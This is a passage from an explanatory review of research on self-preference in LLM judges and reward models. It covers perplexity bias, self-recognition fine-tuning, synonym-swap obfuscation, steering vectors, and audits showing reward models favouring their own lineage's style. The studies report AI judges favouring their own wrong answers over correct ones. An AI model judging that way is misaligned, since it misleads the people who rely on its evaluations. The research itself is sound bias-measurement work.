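A judge can be right to prefer the more predictable of two responses, because garbled grammar and abrupt changes of subject make a text both less predictable and worse. Experts also gave slightly higher ratings to news summaries with lower perplexity. Ohi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's bias towards likely text was weaker for fluency (0.26) than for relevance (0.43), which depends on the data the sentence was supposed to describe. They suggest that likelihood is closely related to fluency, so a judge that favours likely text makes fewer errors when scoring fluency.

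Researchers compare judges with people to account for real quality, but noisy human votes can distort the comparison. If people sometimes vote carelessly, their votes will follow every aspect of quality less closely than a careful judge's verdicts do. Perplexity would then appear to influence the judge too much, even if the judge and the voters valued the same things.

Ratings of creative writing are harder to explain by quality alone. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same model to judge texts and to measure their perplexity. Texts with lower perplexity tended to score higher on all 11 subjective qualities, including originality, novelty and surprise. The result for surprise is unexpected, since more surprising texts should be harder to predict, but that correlation was weak. Some of the unpredictable texts may also have been incoherent,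 which could have lowered all their scores.

### Varying predictability while holding quality fixed

Awuni and colleagues say the question could be settled by changing how predictable a response is without changing its quality. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on search models, which score how relevant a document is to a query. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite human texts at several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often, so the rewrites differed in perplexity but had similar meanings. Human annotators checked that their quality was also similar. For the search model ANCE, average relevance scores fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets.

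Small differences in meaning could still have affected these scores, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity by comparing human documents with versions rewritten by a model. They predicted each document's perplexity only from whether a human or a model had written it, then related the predicted perplexity to the relevance score. Higher perplexity was estimated to lower the score in 16 of 18 combinations of search model and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in 10. This method assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer, the estimate will include the benefit of clarity.

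Wang and colleagues suggest why training might produce such a bias. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that the weight changes that improve a search model's relevance scores tend to point in the same direction as those that improve its word predictions. Learning to score documents could therefore also teach the model to reward predictable ones. Their derivation doesn't cover LLM judges, which produce their verdicts by predicting text.

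As of late 2026, no published study appears to have fully tested whether familiarity itself affects an LLM judge's verdicts. Researchers could write two versions of a response, one more predictable to a Qwen judge (A) and the other to a Llama judge (B). A real difference in quality should lead both judges to prefer the same version, whereas familiarity should lead Qwen to prefer A and Llama to prefer B. That split still wouldn't prove that familiarity was the cause, because training might have separately taught each judge to predict a style and to favour it. Researchers could check this by training a copy of the Qwen judge on ordinary documents in the style of B, without any ratings or examples of good answers. If B became more predictable to the copy and its verdicts moved towards B, that would be much stronger evidence that familiarity itself affects the verdicts.

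## Experiments that alter the text or the judge

Researchers have tried to change self-preference by rewriting responses, training judges further, editing their activations and asking them to reason before they choose a response. A change that reduces the bias can serve as a remedy and help show what caused the bias.

### Training judges to recognise their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that also contain human summaries. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. The score on each question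 was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orderings of the pair.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the authorship question, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles, and both models exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different datasets.

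Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have improved the models' summaries, so better quality probably doesn't explain why the models preferred their own. When judges compared summaries from before and after fine-tuning, the newer ones scored only 0.46 on average, where 0.5 means no preference. Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks. Some tasks involved the length, vowel count or readability of the summaries, and others required the model to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as the copies trained to recognise their own text.

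The control-task results can be read as evidence for other explanations, although Panickssery and colleagues treat them as evidence against those explanations. A copy of the model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whether it is asked about quality or authorship, in which case its self-preference and self-recognition scores would change together without either causing the other. Recognition training has the same weakness, because a model that has seen many examples in which its own summary was the right answer may give that answer to a similar-looking question about quality.

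Position bias could also help produce the line. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 reversed its choice 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. A model that always names the second summary scores 0.5 on both questions. If training makes its answers depend on the texts instead, both scores can move away from 0.5 at once.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Preference may instead influence recognition, since Davidson and colleagues and St. Amand and colleagues later found that models tend to claim to have written whichever text they rate higher. Roytburg and colleagues questioned whether the original judges were biased. In their rerun, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave their own losing summaries about 20 points less support than they gave substitutes, though the substitutes may have been better.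 The rerun also used the judges without recognition training, so it doesn't test whether such training increases self-preference.

### Replacing two words

If recognition causes self-preference, making a judge's text harder to recognise should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* using QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an option and wrote a short justification. The same models then judged pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Mahbub and Feng kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

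DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its true rate was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, judges were more likely to vote for answers they also identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

Mahbub and Feng then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. The same happened with four other judges. The table's middle column covers only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

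| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Accuracy at recognising its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

This improvement could have come from clumsy synonyms that made the wrong answers look worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this by showing the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written the originals, and these judges changed their preferences much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions and found no difference in quality overall.

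The edits therefore affect the model that wrote the text more than other judges, but self-recognition may not be the reason. Mistral Small rarely identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of the verdicts where the rival's was right. It also improved the most of the four models, although its recognition score hardly changed.

Familiarity would explain the results equally well. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from detectors of machine-written text, which rely on small edits changing a text's perplexity most under the model that wrote it. If a judge overrates text it can easily predict, two unexpected words will reduce its support for its own answer more than for another model's answer, whether or not it recognises either.

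Some of these judges may have had no self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their substitute control to the same reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B supported their own wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points less than they supported the substitutes. Llama 4 Scout supported its own 6.5 points more.

The method also worked on code. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder change the style of incorrect programs written by two Llama judges without changing the programs' output on any test. Averaged over six opponents, the share of correct verdicts rose from 25% to 30% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 32% to 48% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these comparisons use very few programs, and a rewrite may also make an error easier for any judge to spot.

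### Rewriting the whole response

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Harmful self-preference rose above its original level, and the judges became better at picking out their own answers. This suggests that word choice isn't the whole cause. If it were, removing all differences in style should have reduced self-preference even more than replacing two words did.

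Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge relies on what the answers claim. It chooses the answer it agrees with and also identifies that answer as its own. This would explain how recognition could improve without stylistic clues. It also means that a recognition score partly measures agreement, which weakens the case that recognition causes the preference. The paraphrases may also have contributed to the preference, because a judge that misunderstood the passage could have made its rival's correct answer less convincing when paraphrasing it.

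Mahbub and Feng then put style and belief in conflict by having each model argue for the option the other had chosen. The judge saw its own wrong option with a justification by its rival, and its rival's correct option with a justification it had written itself. The three stronger judges shifted towards the correct option, whereas the weaker ones shifted further towards their original wrong one. They attribute the stronger judges' shift to a preference for their own style. But stronger models probably write better arguments, so judges that chose the better-argued answer would show the same pattern.

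Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both responses in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and removed it from their panel of outside judges for this test. They again measured bias with the DBG score, which is the win rate the judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives them.

| Judge | Style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
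| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Only the change for the small Llama is large compared with the sampling error of about 2 points, and even that could have come from the rewriting rather than from less bias. Suppose the small Llama picks winners at random, and so gives itself 50% of the wins, while the panel gives it 31%, for a DBG score of 19. If DeepSeek repairs some of the small Llama's weaker responses and the panel's figure rises to 43%, the score drops to 7, although the judge is still picking at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that the meaning had survived by plotting numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting. The two sets overlapped,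 but this check is too coarse to rule out changes in quality.

The two rewriting experiments conflict less than they appear to. A reading question has one right answer, so a judge that misread the passage can still favor the answer that shares its mistake after paraphrasing. Open-ended requests give a judge less to agree or disagree with, so style may matter more. Some preference remained after rewriting in both experiments, which suggests that content contributes to it.

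### Giving two judges the same training data

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried to make the judges themselves more alike. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of chat dialogues, with identical settings. The models' DBG scores fell from 10.5 and 2.1 points to 2.1 and 1.1. (The paper labels the starting models "Instruct", apparently by mistake.)

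Chat training of any kind could have caused part of this drop, because it can make a base model a better judge. In another pairing, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 and the official chat version scored 0.2. The official chat versions of the two models are a fairer comparison, and their developers trained them on different data. They scored 6.1 and 7.6, so the models with shared training data were less biased by 4.0 and 6.5 points.

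Shared data makes the models' responses more similar, as Sun and colleagues found, which could reduce the bias by leaving a judge less of a distinctive style to favour. It could also reduce the bias by teaching both models the same idea of a good response. Because the experiment changed the writing and the judging together, having each trained judge score the original models' responses would help to separate the two effects.

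They also looked for a mechanism in the attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Two judges, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, read responses by both. Each gave its own responses more attention than the other judge gave them. The comparison covers only two closely related models, and it is observational, so the extra attention could be a by-product of the preference. Showing that the attention affects the verdicts would require altering it and checking whether the verdicts change.

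### Steering a judge's activations

Steering changes a model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, and steering adds a fixed vector to them at one layer. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models determined which summary was actually better.

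They made one kind of vector by averaging. If $h$ stands for the activations at a given layer, the vector is

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{unbiased}} - \overline{h}_{\text{biased}}$$

where each term is an average over examples with that kind of verdict. They made the other kind by optimisation, adjusting the vector step by step until the judge gave the rival's summary a higher probability and its own a lower one. They also compared steering with DPO, which does change the weights.

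A good remedy would change the judge's wrong votes for its own outputs and leave its correct votes unchanged. The table shows the share of each kind of vote that changed.

| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
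| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering also reversed justified votes for the judge's own summaries. The averaged vectors came close to reversing every vote the judge cast for itself, which would mean reversing 100% of its biased votes, 100% of its justified votes and 0% of its correct votes for the rival. These vectors may encode little more than an instruction to vote for the other summary, since the biased examples are all votes for the judge's own. The optimised vector reversed fewer justified votes when the judge was not told who wrote each summary, but it reversed half of the correct votes for the rival.

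Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference corresponds at least partly to a single direction in the activations, and that the side effects suggest other directions or something more complex are also involved. The 97% figure is weak evidence for a direction specific to self-preference, because a vector that reversed votes for any reason would produce the same result. DPO was more selective, but its training set included examples of all three kinds of vote, which may have inflated its results. Warning the judge about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of its wrong votes.

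### Judging one quality at a time

A judge that can't tell good responses from bad ones may look neutral, so Yang and colleagues tested ability separately from bias. They gave each of their 20 judges 100 pairs of responses written by other models. In each pair, the responses' average scores from GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at least 2.5 points out of ten. A judge passed if it picked the higher-scoring response at least 80% of the time.

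Of the thirteen judges that passed, six favoured their own responses by more than 8 percentage points on pairs of nearly equal quality, four favoured other models' responses by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had both the highest ability score (87%) and the strongest bias (30.7 points), so recognising good responses doesn't prevent self-preference. Some of the seven failures may be due to position bias, because each pair appeared only once, in random order, and a judge that always picks the first response would score about 50%.

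To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare the two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving a single verdict. The response that won most of the five comparisons won overall. The idea is that a familiar style may sway a general impression more easily than a decision about which response is more accurate.

They tried this on four judges with strong self-preference: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The bias fell in all four, by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9, so the average reduction for the other three must be between 10% and 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure.

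Less consistent verdicts could explain part of the drop, because the measure counts only votes that stay the same in both orders. Suppose a judge is consistent on 80% of pairs, and its own response wins 70% of those. It then picks its own response in both orders in 56% of all pairs, against a baseline of 40%, so its bias is 16 points. If the new format makes it consistent on only 60% of pairs, it picks its own response in 42%, against a baseline of 30%. Its bias falls by a quarter, to 12 points, even though its own response still wins 70% of the consistent pairs.

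### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict produced some of the largest reductions in self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared three conditions: an immediate verdict, a step-by-step explanation followed by a verdict, and a long chain of thought by a related reasoning model. The long chains came from versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the harmful rate on maths, which is how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one.

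| Judge | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |

Qwen2.5 14B also improved with step-by-step reasoning, falling from 59.5% to 27.0%. The reductions were smaller on factual questions, where reworking the problem helps less if the judge has learned the wrong fact.

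The last column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the reasoning models judged their own answers instead of those of the original Llama and Qwen models. Both the judge and the set of wrong answers therefore changed. The strongest model, the reasoning version of Llama 70B, probably had few wrong answers to judge, since its harmful rate was exactly 0% against four of the seven opponents and 50% against another.

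A lower harmful rate also doesn't show that the judge favours itself less, because reasoning can help it notice errors in any answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues used substitute answers to separate these effects and found that reasoning didn't consistently reduce the judge's extra support for its own answers. It reduced this support in some cases but tended to increase it for Qwen models and on the factual questions of MMLU.

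Both results can be true at once. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. With reasoning, these rates fall to 25% and 10%. The judge now chooses its own wrong answers half as often, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 10 to 15 percentage points. This could happen if the judge solves the problem again and repeats its earlier mistake, so that it confirms its own answer and rejects another model's different mistake.

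Other studies also found little benefit from reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that judges were sometimes slightly more biased when they reasoned first than when they gave an immediate verdict. Pombal and colleagues, who used yes/no rubrics, found no effect of reasoning effort on self-preference. On current evidence, reasoning makes judges more accurate on problems they can check, especially in maths, but it doesn't reliably remove their preference for their own answers.

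### What the remedies cost in accuracy

In normal use, nobody knows which of a judge's votes for its own outputs are wrong. A remedy therefore has to be applied to all of them, and it helps only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils.

Replacing two words had mixed effects by this standard. Mahbub and Feng found that accuracy over all pairs with exactly one right answer rose for six of nine judges. The largest gain was 5.35 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, and Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-20B each gained about 2.3. DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.80 points and Llama 4 Maverick lost 1.06.

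A remedy for self-preference can overturn more correct verdicts when the judge is strong, because a strong judge's own answer is usually right. For example, if DeepSeek-V3's answer is better in 66 of 100 pairs, a remedy might correct 3 of the other 34 verdicts but spoil 6 of these 66, lowering accuracy by 3 points. The method also requires knowing which answer the judge wrote, since Mahbub and Feng edited only that one. They did not test replacing words with synonyms in both answers.

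Steering could make the judge much less accurate. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts: 20 wrong votes for itself, 40 justified votes for itself and 40 correct votes for the rival. With authorship hidden, the averaged steering vector would correct about 19 verdicts and spoil 44, while the optimised vector would correct 19 and spoil 39. DPO would correct about 10 and spoil 8. Only DPO would make the judge more accurate on this mix, and only slightly.

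Yang and colleagues report that a judge's ability stayed comparable to the original when it judged five qualities separately. They checked this on pairs with a large difference in quality, where a judge could keep its score while getting worse at close decisions. The method also takes more computation per verdict, as does having the judge reason before it decides. For style rewriting, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared only overall win rates, in which newly correct and newly wrong verdicts can cancel out. Verdicts on individual prompts could therefore have become less accurate even though the measured bias fell.

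## Audits of trained reward models

A reward model that favours a particular model's style must have learned this from its preference data or inherited it from its base model, the language model it started as. Audits of public reward models have found signs of both. Most of the measured effects are small, and some may reflect real differences in quality.

### How preference data can create a bonus for style

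Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of equally good responses in which only one response is in Qwen's style, and labellers chose that one 60% of the time. Let $g$ be the extra reward that the model learns to give Qwen's style. The average Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, which means that the predicted preference matches the labels. Solving for $g$ gives

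$$g = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

More labels of the same kind wouldn't shrink this bonus. They would only make the reward model learn it more precisely.

The labels might favour Qwen's responses because people like Qwen's formatting, or because the labels came from an LLM judge that favours Qwen. A real difference in quality could have the same effect. If Qwen's responses were better in 60% of the pairs, a reward model that couldn't identify the better response in each pair could still lower its loss by rewarding Qwen's style. It would then overrate Qwen's bad responses.

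Best-of-N selection can amplify a modest preference in the labels because it always picks the response with the highest score. With a bonus of 0.41, the reward model predicts that a Qwen-style response would beat an otherwise equal one 60% of the time, but best-of-N selection would choose it over the other every time.

Real datasets contain imbalances of about this size, at least for features that many models share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's public preference data, which several leading open reward models use. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on these features alone would learn bonuses of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. The responses also differed in quality, so part of each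 bonus could be justified.

### Comparing rewards with likelihoods

Fein and colleagues tested for model-style bias by checking whether rewards rise or fall as a text becomes more typical of a given language model. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they first compute the log-likelihood per byte under model $m$:

$$s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

They divide by bytes rather than tokens because different models split the same text into different tokens. Then they subtract the median of the same quantity over the other models in the panel:

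$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \underset{k \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_k$$

Without subtracting the other models' median log-likelihood, the test would mostly measure whether a reward model gives higher scores to predictable text. Suppose Qwen assigns a log-likelihood per byte of −0.30 to a stock polite answer and −0.60 to an unusual one, while the other models' medians are −0.30 and −0.70. The stock answer is more likely under Qwen, but the unusual one is more typical of Qwen because its log-likelihood is 0.10 above the median, while the stock answer's is equal to the median.

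The last step is a Spearman correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward, which compares the responses' rankings on the two measures. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to score text higher when it is more typical of model $m$.

The test used 2,400 real user prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and the responses came from 24 models. The likelihoods came from ten language models. Three of the five reward models were from Skywork and one was from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The table shows every correlation. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 to 0.03 on either side.

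| Text typical of | Ai2 (Llama 8B) | Skywork (Llama 8B) | Skywork (Qwen 8B) | Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
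| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

For each reward model, the average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of the variation in reward ranks associated with a style, so this share was about 1% on average. Each reward model's largest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.37, corresponding to about 5% to 14% of the variation.

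All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, and the four newer ones also did so for Llama 3.1 8B. The Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the Llama 2 chat models, while the DeBERTa model gave it higher scores. The Ai2 and DeBERTa models gave lower scores to text typical of Gemma 2 9B.

The reward models didn't consistently favour their own base models. Skywork's smallest reward model started as Qwen3 0.6B, but its correlation with that model's style was −0.05. Training data may matter more than the base model, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of models. The two 8B Skywork models share a training process but have different base models, and their correlations differ by an average of 0.05 across the ten styles. The average difference is 0.09 between the Ai2 and Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which had different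 training processes.

### Whether the correlations measure style or quality

The correlations don't control for quality. Fein and colleagues pooled the chosen and rejected responses, so a reward model that correctly preferred better responses would show a positive correlation with any model whose typical text is better.

The results for Qwen 2.5 suggest that the rewards may reflect quality more than a Qwen style. All the reward models favoured text typical of the 7B model, and four of the five clearly penalised text typical of the 0.5B model. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers have trouble telling different sizes of Qwen 2.5 apart, but the two models differ obviously in ability.

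The reward models all scored the same responses but differ on Llama 2, so at least one of them must be responding to something other than quality. It could be the DeBERTa model, which got 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Its rewards also correlated with response length (0.61) on that benchmark, so it might be rewarding a feature of Llama 2's writing, such as length, that isn't very specific to Llama 2.

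Pooling responses to different prompts is also a problem, because only reward differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers to coding questions, and Qwen predicts code better than the other models do. Its rewards would correlate positively with Qwen's style even if it never preferred the more Qwen-like of two answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues raise a similar objection to pooled correlations when they discuss length.

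The correlations remained statistically significant with other types of correlation, other ways of normalising the likelihoods and other panels of models. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one choice in the calculation, but these checks don't control for the quality of the responses. A stronger test would compare responses to the same prompt and control for their correctness or human ratings.

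The method also can't cover the styles of GPT or Claude models, because it needs the probability that a model assigns to text it didn't write, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide this. Fein and colleagues think reward models are probably sensitive to these styles too, since common preference datasets contain many responses by GPT and Claude models. An audit could use a classifier like the one trained by Sun and colleagues, and replace the likelihood measure with the classifier's confidence that Claude wrote a text.

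### Whether reward models favour their own lineage

Malik and colleagues found better evidence of a preference that comes from the base model. In an appendix to RewardBench 2, they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Tulu is Ai2's series of models, trained from Llama. Reward models use different scales, so the team ranked the eight responses to each prompt and averaged the ranks.

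Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Tulu. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight, but it was statistically significant. As in the comparison of judges by Awuni and colleagues, differences in response quality can't explain the preference, because every reward model ranked the same responses.

The preference remained when the reward models were grouped by training data, but the data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than models trained on Skywork's data did. Tulu's dataset includes responses written by a Tulu model, so this fits the explanation that reward models learn a style from their data.

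This design can't distinguish a preference for style from a better ability to evaluate certain answers. A Qwen-based reward model may be better at evaluating the kind of argument Qwen produces, and so may detect more of its merits. It might also share Qwen's mistakes.

The correlations from Fein and colleagues allow the same comparison. For text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, they average 0.31 for the two Qwen-based reward models and 0.26 for the two Llama-based ones. For text typical of Llama 3.1 8B, they average 0.14 and 0.15, respectively. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the second is well within the margin of error. Both studies are therefore compatible with a small preference for a reward model's own lineage. Such a preference may also partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better results from reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage.

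### What a reward model inherits from its base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of the base model by giving reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work from 2025, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Neither answer is better than the other, so comparing them largely avoids the problem of controlling for quality.

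The 2026 study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed on the questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

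The language models behind these reward models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to the words, even before any chat training. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues used the result behind DPO, in which the reward for a response depends on the ratio of its probabilities after and before training. If $p$ is the probability of a word under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama, their score is

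$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps words that neither model is likely to produce from dominating the list. The second is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Among the more than 85,000 tokens scored for the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting marker. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

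They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it, but a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer deliberately preserved the base models' ability to generate text during training, which may have preserved the bias too.

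These experiments measure values expressed in single words, which are a small part of how a model writes, but they show how a reward model could come to prefer its own lineage. A Gemma model is more likely than a Llama model to answer "Love", and a Gemma-based reward model gives that answer a higher score, so it rewards what its own base model would say. This also fits the familiarity hypothesis about LLM judges.

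### Preferences for features that many models share

A reward model that gives Qwen-like text high scores may just be rewarding lists, which Qwen and many other models use. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied general style bias by changing the length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness of a response, one feature at a time.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The reward model compared the two rewrites, because comparing the first rewrite with the original would have counted any effect of rewriting as part of the feature's effect. Three people also voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

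Four reward models trained on Skywork's data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 13% for lists. The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so a strong preference for a feature isn't always an error. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the human votes.

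The jargon result shows that a small imbalance in the training data may be enough to produce a bias. Annotators had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models strongly favoured it in the controlled pairs. This is probably partly because the response with the higher score wins even if its lead is small.

A general bias toward style features that models share, such as length and formatting, could produce some of the correlations that Fein and colleagues report. Distinguishing it from a bias toward a particular model's style would require responses that match on these shared features but differ in how typical they are of Qwen.

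### Removing one direction from the activations

Some biases are easy to reduce in a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of responses that differed in one feature, such as a short and a padded version of the same correct maths solution. As Barzdukas and colleagues did for steering, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, here using the final-layer activations $h$. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $p$ that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every response's activations:

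$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

A reward model typically computes its score from the final activations as $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers learned in training. Removing the direction therefore changes the reward to

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The first factor in the subtracted term measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and the second measures how much the reward depends on it.

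Removing the direction worked well for length. The Ai2 reward model's rate of preferring a padded correct answer to an incorrect one rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model's rate rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy on unpadded answers barely changed for either model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across all five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues don't expect the method to work for model style. Length is a single quantity that is easy to change while keeping the answer correct, but a model's style consists of many habits that vary with the prompt, such as how it opens a piece of advice or names a variable in code. Some of these habits also affect quality, so removing them could make the reward model less accurate. Building the direction would also require pairs of responses that differ only in model style. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues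 already considered such pairs difficult to make.

To test how complex each bias is, they trained a simple linear classifier to detect the corresponding feature from a reward model's activations. They then removed the direction the classifier had used and trained a new classifier. The table gives the range of classifier scores across the five reward models. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

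| Feature | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

Removing one direction left style about as hard to detect as length, so the second column doesn't distinguish the two. The first column is better evidence of a difference, because the linear classifier only partly detected style even before the removal. Any other style information the reward model uses must therefore be in a form that this method can't remove. It is still unknown whether removing a style direction would reduce the bias a little.

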